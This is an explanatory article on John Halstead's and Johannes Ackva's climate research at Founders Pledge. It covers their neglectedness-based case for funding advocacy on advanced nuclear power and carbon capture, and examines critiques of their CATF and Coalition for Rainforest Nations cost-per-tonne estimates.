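# John Halstead's climate research at Founders Pledge: neglected technologies, charity recommendations and the comparison with existential risks

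## What was John Halstead's climate research at Founders Pledge?

John Halstead is a researcher with a doctorate in political philosophy from Oxford. Between 2018 and 2020, at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, he wrote and co-wrote a series of reports on how donors can do the most about climate change. He was Head of Applied Research there, according to his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum. His central advice was to fund advocacy for low-carbon technologies that other funders overlook. From 2021 he studied climate change as a threat to humanity's long-term future and judged it much smaller than risks such as artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics.

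Members of Founders Pledge promise to give money and then decide where to send it, with help from the research team. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to charity* describes how the researchers pick pressing problems, compare the possible solutions, and only then look for organisations that carry out the best ones. A report takes them two to six months, and they spend around 20 days on each organisation they recommend.

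They also research subjects that members ask about. Halstead noted in *New research on effective climate charities* (2018), the forum post announcing his first report, that people often asked about climate change. This limits what the report could settle, because donors who have already chosen climate change want the best option within it and don't need to know whether malaria nets would do more good.

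### The advice that the 2018 report replaced

Halstead's second reason for the new work, given in the same post, was that he and his colleagues had been relying on old research by Giving What We Can. This organisation is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for the ways of giving that do the most good. Giving What We Can once evaluated charities, and it recommended Cool Earth to climate donors. Cool Earth is a non-profit that supports the livelihoods of rainforest communities so that they have less need to let loggers in. It used the endorsement to present itself as the most cost-effective charity working on climate change.

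The endorsement rested on an estimate that Cool Earth kept a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air for about $1, when other direct work typically cost around $10. Sanjay, a forum author, challenged the estimate in *Why we have over rated Cool Earth*, written after Halstead's report came out. Giving What We Can had assumed that a stretch of forest had a 28% chance of being logged without Cool Earth and a 0.5% chance with it. But loggers turned away by one village can cut trees elsewhere, which would cancel the benefit to the atmosphere. Many of the loggers in Peru had already travelled several hundred kilometres, so having to go a little further seemed unlikely to stop them. Members of Cool Earth's partner communities would be less likely to move on, but Cool Earth estimated that they did only about 3% of the logging. It argued that this share would be much larger without its support, but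 had no data from neighbouring communities to prove it.

Giving What We Can had last updated the analysis in 2016. One commenter on Sanjay's post recalled that two interns with no background in the subject had written the underlying reports, presumably in about two months. Some commenters said everyone knew the result was tentative, while others had met many donors who treated it as settled.

Halstead's report, *Climate change* (2018), recommended the Clean Air Task Force and the Coalition for Rainforest Nations instead of Cool Earth. Cool Earth published a reply on 31 August 2018, quoting the report's main reason for passing it over: judging whether forest projects really save carbon is difficult, and Founders Pledge did "not feel confident in our ability to assess these ourselves". Founders Pledge therefore preferred work within REDD+, the UN scheme that pays developing countries for reducing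 deforestation and has its own verification process. Cool Earth objected that this verification often takes up to five years and that the scheme has largely left out the people who live in the forest. Those are fair complaints about REDD+, but they do not answer the point about displaced loggers. Halstead had no direct evidence that Cool Earth's projects failed, but he had reasons to doubt that anyone could show they worked.

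### Who wrote what, and when

Halstead wrote the 2018 report alone. In *Safeguarding the future* (2019), also written for Founders Pledge, he urged members who value future generations to make the survival of civilisation a top priority. So his interest in long-term risks began while he was still advising climate donors.

Johannes Ackva joined Founders Pledge in autumn 2019, after five years at a think tank where he advised decision makers on climate policy, and he has led its climate work since 2020. He and Halstead wrote two reports together. The first, *Climate & lifestyle report*, appeared on 10 February 2020 and found donations far more effective than personal choices such as flying less. The second, *Climate change executive summary*, followed on 6 October 2020 and restated the case for the charity recommendations.

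In 2021 Halstead began work on *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report. It was part of the research for *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book on longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Halstead was also a research fellow at the Forethought Foundation and now works independently.

Ackva and his colleagues wrote Founders Pledge's later climate publications, including the guide *Navigating the changing landscape of climate philanthropy* (dated 30 November 2021 on Founders Pledge's *Climate News & Research* page) and *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Halstead continued to write some advice for donors. Giving What We Can, whose old research he had set out to replace, later published his page *Addressing climate change*, which directs readers to the climate fund that Ackva built at Founders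 Pledge.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

No one can run a controlled trial of climate policy advocacy. Halstead needed some other way to compare options, and he used three scores that are common in effective altruism. Importance is the amount of good that a full solution would do. Neglectedness is how little money and attention a problem or solution receives relative to its importance. Tractability is how much progress additional effort buys. Multiplied together, they give an estimate of what an extra dollar achieves:

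good per extra dollar = (good from solving the whole problem) × (share solved for each 1% rise in spending) × (percentage rise in spending from one dollar)

Suppose that full success in a popular field would avoid 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that funders already spend $100 million a year there. Full success in an obscure field would avoid only 60 million tonnes, but funders spend just $1 million a year on it. In both fields, a 1% rise in spending solves 0.1% of the problem. A $100,000 donation to the popular field would raise spending by 0.1%, solve 0.01% of the problem and avoid 10,000 tonnes, at $10 a tonne. The same donation to the obscure field would raise spending by 10%, solve 1% of the problem and avoid 600,000 tonnes, at about 17 cents a tonne. The donation would therefore avoid 60 times as much carbon dioxide in the obscure field, even though that field is less important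 overall.

The reasoning is that funding has diminishing returns, because the first funders in a field take the cheapest opportunities and leave the harder ones to later funders. In Founders Pledge's example from global health, mental illness causes twice the disease burden of HIV but receives a fiftieth of the development assistance, or a hundredth as much money per unit of burden.

But this comparison assumes that the two fields are equally tractable. If progress in the obscure field is a hundred times harder, the same $100,000 avoids only 6,000 tonnes there, and the popular field is the better choice. Low funding may also be a sign of that difficulty. An employee of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory made this objection in a comment on Halstead's 2018 announcement, arguing that donors had moved away from nuclear power because it could not compete on cost, so its small budget should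 have counted against it. Halstead replied that he did think the nuclear work was more likely to fail than to succeed, but that the potential benefit was large enough to justify the bet. His answer is coherent, but it makes the argument depend less on existing funding, which a researcher can look up, and more on a guess about the odds of success.

The same commenter also argued that the value of one intervention depends on how the others fare. Protecting rainforest looks cheap per tonne today, but if other emissions continue, warming may turn the Amazon into savanna and release the carbon anyway. Halstead answered that the estimate of cost per tonne should include any risk of reversal, and that donors should still work through the options from the cheapest upwards. The commenter accepted the principle but pointed out that, with the risk included, rainforest protection no longer looked cheap.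 The commenter seems right about the practice. The three scores are useful for sorting a long list, but the order can change once someone models how the options affect one another.

### Climate change as one of three energy problems

By 2020 the researchers had added to these scores a test of whether a solution still works if the world uses far more energy. The test came from a new framing of climate change that Ackva presented at the EAGxVirtual conference in *An update to our thinking on climate change* (2020). Burning fossil fuels for energy causes about 80% of human greenhouse gas emissions, so Ackva treated climate change as chiefly an energy problem and grouped it with two other energy problems, air pollution and energy poverty. He called the three the triple challenge.

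In the talk, Ackva said that air pollution caused at least 5 million premature deaths a year, about half from fossil fuels and half from indoor smoke from burning wood, dung and crop waste. He said that about a billion people had no electricity and about 3 billion cooked with these biomass fuels. He expected existing policies to lead to about 3 degrees of warming.

The framing adds a benefit, because a charity that helps to replace coal also prevents deaths from air pollution, and for the next few decades these health gains may outweigh the gains from a cooler climate. But cleaner power stations do little for a family that cooks over a wood fire. Historically, people have escaped indoor smoke by growing richer and switching to denser fuels, usually fossil fuels. A climate policy that made energy scarce or expensive in poor countries could therefore prolong one of the three problems while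 easing another, as Ackva acknowledged.

Founders Pledge's *Climate change report* (2020), the web version of the October summary, estimates how much energy demand could grow. If 11 billion people were alive in 2100 and each used as much energy as the average Bulgarian did in 2020, about half the average in rich countries, the world would need 310,000 terawatt-hours a year, compared with about 160,000 in 2020. Population growth and higher use per person contribute roughly equally to this increase. Even with 10 billion people, the world would need about 280,000 terawatt-hours.

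Differences in energy use account for 80% of the variation between countries in the Human Development Index, a measure that combines income, health and education. Ackva and Halstead conceded that they could not tell whether energy use causes development or the reverse. Their argument relies only on the claims that poor countries will use more energy as they grow richer and that a climate strategy should not depend on their energy use staying low.

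Emissions from energy equal the amount of energy used multiplied by the carbon released per unit. If energy use doubles, halving the carbon per unit only keeps emissions the same. Ackva and Halstead calculated that replacing just the world's coal-fired power stations with nuclear plants would take 20 years at a rate of one plant a week, with each plant among the largest ever built.

### Three ways to reach emissions abroad

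Founders Pledge advised donors who mostly lived in rich countries, but most of the growth in energy demand over the following decades would come from outside Europe and North America. Cutting emissions at home would leave most of the problem unaddressed, so the researchers looked for ways a donation in one country could lower emissions across the world. Ackva compared three of them.

Climate finance pays for emission cuts in developing countries, where emissions are rising and avoiding a tonne is usually cheap. Ackva saw little political support for it. He noted that the Green Climate Fund, a UN body, had collected about $10 billion in total, against a goal he gave as $100 billion a year. (The $100 billion was actually the rich countries' target for climate finance through all channels, so the comparison exaggerates the shortfall.) Funders also have to work out which projects would have gone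 ahead without them, which proved hard under the Clean Development Mechanism, an earlier UN scheme that let rich countries buy credits from projects in poorer ones.

Policy leadership relies on other countries copying a strong measure that one rich country adopts. Without this imitation, the case for it is weak, since rich countries account for little of the growth in emissions and many already have climate policies. Ackva was then investigating the Climate Leadership Council, which hoped that other countries would follow if the United States adopted a carbon price. In 2018 Halstead had set aside American carbon pricing as intractable, but said he would look again if Democrats won both Congress and the presidency.

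Once a low-carbon technology is cheaper than coal, people in other countries buy it for their own reasons, so energy innovation needs neither large transfers of money nor imitation. The main example in Founders Pledge's summary is Germany, which subsidised solar panels on a huge scale from the early 2000s. The subsidies had a modest effect on German emissions but helped to lower the price of solar power worldwide. Two years before that summary, Halstead had cited Germany as a warning, because it had spent billions on renewables without reducing emissions per head while it closed its nuclear plants. The two judgements are compatible, since the warning concerned German emissions and the later example concerned the world price of solar panels. Still, one success picked with hindsight is weak evidence of how often such spending succeeds.

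A private donor cannot match a national subsidy programme, so the advice was to fund advocacy, in the hope that a charity with a budget of a few million dollars could influence how governments spend billions on innovation. Ackva presented innovation as the lever his team had studied most, but did not rule out the other two. In response to the objection that solar and wind had already succeeded and the job was done, he said that the International Energy Agency considered only seven of the 39 technologies needed to meet climate goals to be on track.

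## Why did it favour neglected technologies such as advanced nuclear and carbon capture?

Halstead favoured advanced nuclear power and carbon capture mainly because other donors gave them little money. Advanced nuclear means new reactor designs that aim to be cheaper or more widely usable than existing plants. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) traps carbon dioxide at a power plant or factory and buries it. Halstead thought the world would need both technologies as well as solar and wind power, and he did not argue that either was better than solar or wind, but he thought a donation would achieve more where there was less money already.

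### The 2018 ranking

In the 2018 report, Halstead scored each kind of climate work on importance, neglectedness and tractability, then ranked them. SoGive, a charity-analysis group, reproduces his table in its review, *Why we think the Founders Pledge report overrates CfRN*. Halstead allowed a margin of error of roughly six points, so he treated the top four, which included forestry, as a group. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) also scored very well. Halstead later said its high priority was almost enough on its own to decide his choice of the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), a US environmental group that had campaigned successfully for CCS.

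He ranked only the options he had time to assess, which left out plant-based and cultured meat. These may have as much potential as some of the options he scored, and far less funding. He also left out electric transport, but expected it to score poorly because it already received plenty of attention.

In the discussion under *New research on effective climate charities*, the commenter from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory compared Halstead's estimates of importance with those of Project Drawdown, an organisation that ranks climate solutions by how much they could cut emissions. The figures are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided:

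| Estimate | Nuclear | Wind and solar |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead | 136 | 135 |
| Project Drawdown | 16 | 171 |

On Halstead's figures, nuclear power and renewables are equally important, so their ranking depends on how neglected each one is. He said in the discussion that he had ranked solar and wind lower because they already had funding, but that he still expected them to play a large part.

Project Drawdown's figures make nuclear power look much less important, but the scores were on a logarithmic scale, which shrinks large differences. Suppose a score rises by two points for each tenfold increase. Cutting nuclear power from 136 to 16 then lowers its score by 1.9 points, and raising wind and solar from 135 to 171 adds 0.2 to theirs. The total change is 2.1 points, much less than a six-point margin.

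Neglectedness could also outweigh it. According to Founders Pledge's *Three simple reasons why we think pro-nuclear climate philanthropy should (at least) triple*, less than $1 in every $40 that donors give to clean electricity goes to nuclear power. A fortyfold funding gap is worth 3.2 points on the same scale. Even with Project Drawdown's estimates, an extra dollar for nuclear power would do nearly four times as much good as one for wind and solar, if the two are equally tractable. That advantage disappears if nuclear advocacy is only a quarter as likely to succeed. Whether donors can make any difference to nuclear power therefore matters more than the dispute over gigatonnes.

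Halstead also distrusted Project Drawdown because he could not tell where its numbers came from and because it assessed each technology separately, even though the value of one power source depends on what else is on the grid. His own figures came from models used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. He called his nuclear calculation "admittedly crude" but thought the result was roughly the right size.

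### Why unpopular technologies?

Supporters of cheap clean technology hope it will spread without any international agreement, which is a reason to fund any technology whose price can still fall, popular or not. In his 2020 talk, Ackva explained why he preferred the unpopular ones. About a quarter of emissions come from sectors such as steel, cement, aviation and shipping, where the existing low-carbon options cost too much or can't expand enough. The technologies that were making good progress, such as solar power and electric cars, had been popular long before they made commercial sense. Public support for solar power since the 1970s had helped it win research money and subsidies, which brought down its price. Ackva wanted donors to help other technologies progress in the same way.

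*A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* (Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh, November 2021) cites an estimate that, without German subsidies, 32% of the worldwide solar adoption that resulted from better technical efficiency would not have happened. This is a large effect for one country's subsidies, although it covers only one of the causes of solar power's growth.

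Nuclear power may not get cheaper the way solar power did, because factories make identical solar panels by the million, while a conventional reactor is a huge construction project. The US government has funded nuclear research since the 1950s, and American reactors are still expensive, so attention does not always make a technology cheap. Some advanced designs are meant to cut costs by moving more of the work into factories, but nobody knew in 2018 whether that would succeed.

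SoGive also pointed out that protecting a forest prevents emissions immediately, while innovation may take many years to have an effect. If warming sets off processes such as the release of greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, avoiding a tonne of emissions now could do more good than avoiding one in 2050. SoGive had not studied this in depth, and Halstead does not seem to have allowed for it in his ranking.

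### The case for clean firm power

Clean firm power is low-carbon electricity that is available on demand, from sources such as nuclear, geothermal or gas plants with CCS. Solar and wind power depend on the weather, but the commenter pointed out that developers were offering them with storage for less than the $60 per megawatt-hour that Halstead's report gave for nuclear power.

Halstead thought levelised cost, the usual measure, was the wrong way to compare energy sources. It divides a plant's lifetime costs by its electricity output, so it treats a megawatt-hour on a sunny afternoon as equal to one on a still winter night. He preferred to compare the cost of whole electricity systems, including the storage, transmission and backup that each mix of sources needs.

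Suppose solar power costs $30 per megawatt-hour and nuclear power costs $80. If a grid has little solar power, people can use everything a new panel produces, and solar is much cheaper. Once the grid has a lot of solar power, two-thirds of a new panel's output may come when there is no use for it. Each useful megawatt-hour then costs $90, so nuclear power is cheaper.

But the same reasoning can count against nuclear power. Most of the cost of a reactor is in building it. If it stands idle half the time because solar power is plentiful, its electricity costs close to $160 per megawatt-hour. A plant that is cheap to build but expensive to run may be better at supplying power when solar output is low, so a grid can need clean firm power without needing reactors.

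The two men disagreed about the share of renewables at which costs start to climb. Halstead said that in studies of the cheapest electricity systems, renewables made up between 50% and 80% of the mix, and that the higher figure required a huge expansion of transmission between continents. The commenter cited research from two US national laboratories in which renewables reached 80% without a significant increase in cost, but he agreed that storage for the last 20% would be expensive. Both therefore thought that cheap solar and wind power would not easily supply the remaining electricity.

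In 2020, Founders Pledge cited a 2018 study by Nestor Sepulveda and colleagues, who modelled nearly 1,000 cases with different carbon limits, technology costs and regions. In the fully decarbonised cases, including clean firm power made electricity 10% to 62% cheaper. Batteries have become far cheaper since then, so savings at the top of that range are less certain. The open question now is how much firm power a grid needs, and what kind.

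Halstead also argued that the debate was too narrow, because electricity is only part of the energy problem. He said that renewables could do little for most of industry and half of transport, which would need CCS, nuclear power and synthetic fuels. The commenter asked what nuclear power could contribute there, since Halstead's own estimate counted only the coal and gas power that nuclear would replace. Halstead answered that reactors could supply industrial heat or make synthetic fuels. This is possible, but renewable electricity can make synthetic fuels too. The argument is stronger for CCS, because making cement releases carbon dioxide from the limestone itself, even if all the plant's energy is clean.

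### Does low funding mean low promise?

The commenter argued that nuclear power could not compete on cost, citing four recent American reactors that had all gone far over budget. Two were under construction at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Developers had recently abandoned the other two, in South Carolina, and the main contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The commenter added that the US Department of Energy already spent heavily on nuclear power, so the field could lack charitable money and still be well funded. He thought the case for CATF rested on its CCS work alone.

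Halstead argued that high costs were not inherent in nuclear power, because China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had built reactors cheaply. He thought CATF's nuclear work was worth supporting even though it would probably fail, because success could bring the cost of nuclear power down to around the price of gas in many countries.

The foreign examples show that reactors can be built cheaply, but not that an American advocacy group can make this happen. Low cost also hasn't made nuclear power dominant in China, which added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025 and about 2 gigawatts of nuclear. Reactors run for many more hours a year than wind and solar farms, but this offsets only a small part of the difference in capacity.

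The evidence on why donors gave so little to these technologies is mixed. Axios' *Foundations wary of carbon capture and nukes in climate fight* (2018) covers an analysis by Matthew Nisbet, a communications professor at Northeastern University, of $567 million in climate and energy grants that major philanthropies made between 2011 and 2015. The philanthropies gave little to carbon capture and nothing to nuclear power. Careful judgement could explain a small share for nuclear power, but because experts disagreed widely about its prospects, giving nothing looks more like aversion.

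Founders Pledge makes two further arguments that the neglect is real. The first is that many foundations and their staff come from an environmental tradition that is uncomfortable with nuclear power, and they worry about their reputations. The second is that promising nuclear projects struggle to raise money when similar projects on other subjects would have several willing funders. The first argument fits Nisbet's findings. The second is weaker, because the examples are confidential and because projects would also struggle if funders had rejected nuclear power on its merits. Founders Pledge also has an interest in the conclusion, having put more than $10 million into nuclear work since 2018.

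The commenter offered to bet Halstead $100, at even odds, that within ten years no one in the United States would build a reactor of at least 150 megawatts that began construction in 2019 or later and sold its power through competitive bidding. Halstead declined, saying the bet would not test their real disagreement, which was about the role of renewables in the cheapest future system. He expected no effect from CATF's nuclear work before the mid-2020s, and agreed that more projects would probably go over budget in the meantime.

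As of late 2026, no reactor has met the terms. The Vogtle reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, but their construction began long before 2019. TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, broke ground on a 345-megawatt advanced reactor in Wyoming in 2024 and plans to finish it around 2030. The bet would have expired in 2028, so Halstead would almost certainly have lost. He was right that ten years was too short to judge new reactor designs, but his reply did not propose a fairer test, such as a bet on the cost of the first few advanced reactors.

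### How neglectedness changed

A donor who relies on neglectedness has to keep checking it, because other donors change how much they give. Shortly after Halstead's first report, the Hewlett Foundation's *Pledge marks largest-ever philanthropic investment in climate mitigation* (2018) announced that 29 philanthropists would give $4 billion over five years, or $800 million a year. Ackva and colleagues estimated that, by 2020, foundations were giving about $2 billion a year, and foundations and individual donors together were giving $5–10 billion. According to Founders Pledge, ClimateWorks, which tracks climate giving, put the total for 2023 at $9.3–15.8 billion.

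Most of the new money went to causes that were already popular. The Bezos Earth Fund, set up by Amazon's founder, had promised $10 billion over the decade, and in its early grants it favoured forests, other natural solutions and environmental justice. A separate alliance promised $2.5 billion over five years for renewables in developing countries. Funding for industry roughly doubled in 2021 but was still only about 2% of the total. Ackva and colleagues also showed that nuclear power could become more neglected even if its funding didn't fall. If it had received a quarter of all clean electricity funding up to 2020, a deliberately generous assumption, the new money for renewables would have cut its share to about 6%.

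Founders Pledge later made a much lower estimate of nuclear philanthropy, at $5–10 million a year in 2022 and 2023, rising to $10–20 million by 2025. That is 0.1–0.2% of all climate giving and at most 2.5% of giving to clean electricity. The researchers took the relevant charities' budgets from tax filings and guessed what share of each charity's work concerned nuclear power. For CATF, they assumed that 10–25% of its work in the United States did. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but nuclear power's share would still be tiny.

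The same article argues that political support has made nuclear work more promising. Thirty-one countries have pledged to triple nuclear capacity by 2050, and the World Bank has lifted its ban on financing reactors. Founders Pledge sees more policies for charities to influence and a better chance of success. But governments and companies are now putting more money into nuclear power, so the field as a whole is less neglected, even if charities still receive little.

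Giving was also uneven between regions. In the 2021 data, about 35% of climate philanthropy went to the United States and 10% to Europe. Ackva and colleagues say in one place that these regions will produce at most 15% of emissions this century, but elsewhere give shares that add up to 20% (12% for the United States, 7% for the European Union and 1% for the United Kingdom). On either figure, the regions' share of funding was more than twice their share of emissions. They did not call this a mistake, because policies in rich countries can make technology cheaper for everyone, and they thought these indirect effects could easily be ten times as large as domestic emissions cuts.

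Founders Pledge concluded that advocacy for innovation in the United States had become less neglected. After Joe Biden's election in 2020, it gave $850,000 to CATF and $400,000 to Carbon180, a group that promotes carbon removal. It then found that short-term American policy work had enough money, and looked to Europe and to fast-growing economies, where a coal plant built today may run for decades even if cleaner power becomes cheap. A large new grant helped CATF expand into China, India, Southeast Asia and other regions.

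Four years later, in March 2025, the American funding gap opened again when Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organisation, closed its climate policy programme. American innovation policy is again a theme of Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025), which lists the Innovation Initiative among the fund's grantees. Halstead could not have anticipated either change in his 2018 scores. His method has lasted better than his ranking because Ackva and his colleagues kept applying it to new funding data.

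### Insurance against extreme warming

The 2021 guide added a reason to support neglected technologies that does not depend on how much money they receive. Climate damage rises faster than temperature. In the economic model Ackva and colleagues used as an example, damage grows about fivefold between 1.5 and 3 degrees of warming, and another eightfold between 3 and 6. They agreed with critics that such models probably underestimate the damage, but their argument relied only on the shape of the damage curve.

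If damage at 1.5 degrees of warming counts as 1, it is 5 at 3 degrees and 40 at 6 degrees. On a smooth curve through these points, cutting warming from 3 to 2.5 degrees prevents about 1.7 units of damage, while cutting it from 5 to 4.5 degrees prevents about 6.3, between three and four times as much.

A world that warms by 5 degrees is probably one where the popular solutions have fallen short, perhaps because solar and wind power ran into limits on land, transmission or storage. Advanced nuclear power and carbon capture and storage would be especially valuable in that world, so funding them now is a form of insurance. They are therefore worth more than their average contribution across all possible futures would suggest.

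The value of this insurance depends on how likely extreme warming is. On the curve above, half a degree of warming in a 5-degree world carries as much weight as in a 3-degree world only if the 5-degree world is at least 28% as likely. Ackva and colleagues themselves noted that extreme warming had become much less likely than people once thought, which makes the insurance less valuable. The argument also applies to geothermal power and any other technology that would still work if solar and wind power stalled, so it supports backing several such technologies rather than favouring nuclear power.

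## Which charities did it recommend, and do the cost estimates hold up?

In 2018 Halstead recommended CATF and the Coalition for Rainforest Nations (CfRN). He estimated that CATF's future projects would keep a tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent out of the air for $0.29, and CfRN's for $0.12. SoGive's *Climate change donation recommendations* gives his ranges as $0.03 to $5.50 for CATF and $0.02 to $0.72 for CfRN. Neither estimate is reliable enough to treat as the actual cost per tonne. CATF still looks like a good choice for reasons that don't depend on the estimate, but Founders Pledge stopped recommending CfRN in 2020.

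### The two charities and their rivals

CATF began by campaigning against pollution from American coal plants, and later began working on advanced nuclear power, zero-carbon fuels and methane. Halstead chose it mainly for its record of changing policy. Its biggest recent success was the 2018 reform of 45Q, a US tax credit that pays companies for each tonne of carbon dioxide they capture and store or use. One of Halstead's sources thought it "very unlikely that the bill would exist at all" without CATF.

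CfRN is an intergovernmental organisation of more than 50 rainforest countries, which the leaders of Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica founded in 2004. A year later it launched the proposal that became REDD+. Unlike an ordinary charity, it has a seat at the UN climate talks, where it represents all the largest rainforest countries except Brazil.

Halstead left the rejected charities out of his report to save space, and later thought he should have included more detail. He gave his reasons in reply to a reader's question under *New research on effective climate charities*. Third Way and Energy for Humanity had fewer big policy successes than CATF. The European arm of the Environmental Defense Fund did good work, but it was large and well funded, and CATF had conceived and led many of its successful campaigns. Bellona was one of the few groups promoting CCS in Europe, but it seemed to be struggling.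 Sandbag had a good approach but no major success on CCS. He distrusted the confrontational style of Environmental Progress, a pro-nuclear group, and doubted that it deserved all the credit it claimed. On forests, he preferred CfRN to the Environmental Defense Fund because CfRN had a seat at the talks.

These comparisons are sensible, but some rely on private conversations about who deserved credit for a law or treaty, so outsiders can't easily check them.

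### A donation or an electric car?

In Founders Pledge's *Climate & lifestyle report* (2020), Ackva and Halstead cited research that switching to an electric car cuts a driver's emissions from about 2.4 tonnes a year to 1.4. They doubled the saving to 2 tonnes for places that cap emissions from electricity, because under a firm cap any extra emissions from charging the car force cuts elsewhere. Most of the remaining emissions come from manufacturing the car. The higher figure depends on governments keeping to their caps.

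In his 2020 talk, Ackva imagined someone who buys an electric car and inspires ten others to do the same, saving about 20 tonnes. He said donating $1,000 to Founders Pledge's top climate charities would do 100 times as much. That implies about 2,000 tonnes, or 50 cents a tonne.

The report itself said only that the recommended charities had avoided a tonne for less than $10 in expectation, meaning after allowing for the chance that they made no difference. At $10 a tonne, the donation avoids 100 tonnes, which is five times what the cars save in a year, not 100 times. Over ten years, the eleven cars would avoid about 200 tonnes, so the donation avoids more only if each tonne costs less than $5. Few drivers will inspire ten others, though, and the donation avoids more than a single car would over that time, even at $10 a tonne.

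Ackva and Halstead did not want donors to treat their gifts as offsets. At $10 a tonne, someone who emits 20 tonnes a year could offset those emissions on paper for $200 and then stop giving, though many people could afford far more. They also argued that a later donation doesn't undo the harm from emissions that have already warmed the planet.

### Did the rainforest estimate survive?

Under REDD+, countries are supposed to receive $5 for each tonne by which their emissions from deforestation fall below a reference level based on their past. Sanjay, who reviewed CfRN for SoGive, found that most of the money had never arrived. By 2017 the UN had approved 6.3 billion tonnes of reductions, worth $31.5 billion at that rate. Funders had pledged around $10 billion and paid for only about 255 million tonnes, or 4% of the approved total.

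Sanjay worried that rainforest countries would lose faith in the scheme. Brazil had produced more than 90% of the reductions, and under President Jair Bolsonaro it had cut its spending on preventing deforestation by 95%. Even a full payment would have covered only about a quarter of what a country gives up by leaving its forest standing, according to a McKinsey study that CfRN cited. CfRN strongly disagreed with the review, saying that the UN database missed some payments and that the early money was meant to show that the scheme could work. But the new funding it listed came to about $2.4 billion, far less than the shortfall.

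This shortfall seemed to undermine Halstead's model. Even his pessimistic case assumed that $5 billion would reach REDD+, but the payments so far were worth about $1.3 billion. Halstead replied that the same case assumed a cost of $30 a tonne, six times the $5 that Sanjay used. His $5 billion would therefore avoid about 167 million tonnes, fewer than the 255 million that funders had already paid for. This is a good defence of the pessimistic case, but it gives less support to the $0.12 estimate, which relied on more optimistic assumptions about money that funders had promised but not paid.

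Sanjay's other main objection was that governments might have spent the REDD+ money on something else worthwhile. Suppose CfRN persuades a government to move $100 million into forests from other climate work. If the forest projects avoid a tonne for $20 and the other work would have done so for $25, the money avoids 5 million tonnes instead of 4 million, so CfRN has added only 1 million tonnes. If the other work would have cost $15 a tonne, moving the money would increase emissions.

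Halstead accepted this in principle but said that almost every cost estimate ignores it, and he doubted that the money would otherwise have done much good. Another commenter pointed out that CfRN is a special case because its main purpose is to change how other people spend their money, so the estimate depends heavily on what those people would otherwise have done with it. The commenter was right, but neither side knew how much REDD+ money had been diverted from useful projects. Sanjay had the impression that governments usually took it from existing climate or aid budgets.

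The two also disagreed about credit. Sanjay thought it too generous to attribute all the benefits of future private funding to CfRN. Halstead didn't think dividing up credit made sense. He asked instead how much later countries would have agreed on a system for protecting forests if CfRN had never existed, and guessed two to five years, perhaps much longer. This is the right way to think about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. But his answer is a guess, and CfRN looks two and a half times as effective if the delay is five years rather than two.

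Gosnell, Dickson and colleagues (2022), at the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated the cost of REDD+ itself. They were 80% confident that most of its reductions over the next decade would cost $6 to $62 a tonne. They allowed for the possibility that up to 40% of the claimed reductions would have happened anyway, and that 20–30% would not last. The only randomised trial they found covered 121 villages in Uganda, where researchers offered forest owners in about half the villages $28 a year for each hectare they preserved. Over two years, tree cover fell by 4.2% in those villages and by 9.1% in the others. The cost was $2.60 a tonne if the owners never cleared the forest they had saved, but about $48 if they cleared it quickly once the payments stopped.

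This range is the cost of protecting forest, not of persuading governments to pay for it, so it is compatible with Halstead's $0.12. For Halstead's figure to hold, each dollar donated to CfRN would need to bring in between $50 and about $500 of extra REDD+ spending. Sanjay considered $4 raised for each dollar spent a reasonable return on ordinary fundraising. At that rate, the cost would be $1.50 to $15.50 a tonne. CfRN might do far better because it helped to create REDD+.

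Gosnell and colleagues became less confident in their range in 2023, after Matthew Dahlhausen of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory questioned how they treated permanence. If the carbon has to stay out of the air for 1,000 years instead of 100, the bottom of the range rises from $6 to $206.

Founders Pledge's *Climate & lifestyle*, a post that accompanied the 2020 report, still recommended the climate charities CATF and CfRN, and Ackva still included CfRN in his talk that year. By December 2020, Founders Pledge's top choices were CATF, the carbon-removal group Carbon180 and TerraPraxis, which works mainly on nuclear power (Gunther 2020, *They aren't the names you know*). Halstead later listed the same three on his page for Giving What We Can.

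The most likely reason is a change of strategy. In October 2020 Founders Pledge told donors to support advocacy for innovation in neglected technologies, and an organisation that raises money for forests doesn't fit that advice. Sanjay's criticisms may also have contributed, since Halstead had told him that the team would soon reassess its old recommendations.

### How a tax credit became 11 cents a tonne

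The best-known estimate for CATF concerns its work on 45Q. In an appendix to their 2021 guide, Ackva and colleagues assumed a 95% chance that other groups would have pushed for the reform without CATF. Otherwise, it would have come two years later. They also assumed a 50% chance that the credit has no effect on carbon capture. Together these leave a 2.5% chance that CATF's campaign brought forward two years of real reductions:

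expected reduction = 5% × 50% × (reduction from two extra years of the credit)

The campaign cost about $4 million, and the estimate for the United States alone was $1.63 a tonne, which implies an expected reduction of about 2.5 million tonnes. Dividing that by 2.5% gives about 98 million tonnes over the two years, or 49 million a year, if everything worked. CATF supplied the campaign's cost and published the study behind the predicted effects, so the estimate is not independent evidence.

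The 11-cent figure also includes the effect on the rest of the world. More carbon capture in the United States should make the technology cheaper, so other countries should use more of it. Ackva and colleagues assumed a learning rate of 10%, meaning the cost falls by 10% each time total capacity doubles. They started from the 240 megawatts at Petra Nova, a Texas coal plant with carbon capture, and calculated that 45Q could halve the cost by 2030. They then assumed this would increase the use of CCS by an amount equal to a tenth of its average level in four scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 degrees.

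The learning rate makes a large difference over several doublings. Ackva and colleagues planned to use 8% in their next version, while Ackva gives about 25% for solar power:

| Learning rate | Cost after five doublings | Capacity needed to halve the cost, starting from 240 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 66% of the start | 76 gigawatts |
| 10% | 59% | 23 gigawatts |
| 25% | 24% | 1.3 gigawatts |

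If companies built 23 gigawatts, even a learning rate of 8% would cut the cost by 42%, so the estimate depends more on whether they build that much than on the exact rate.

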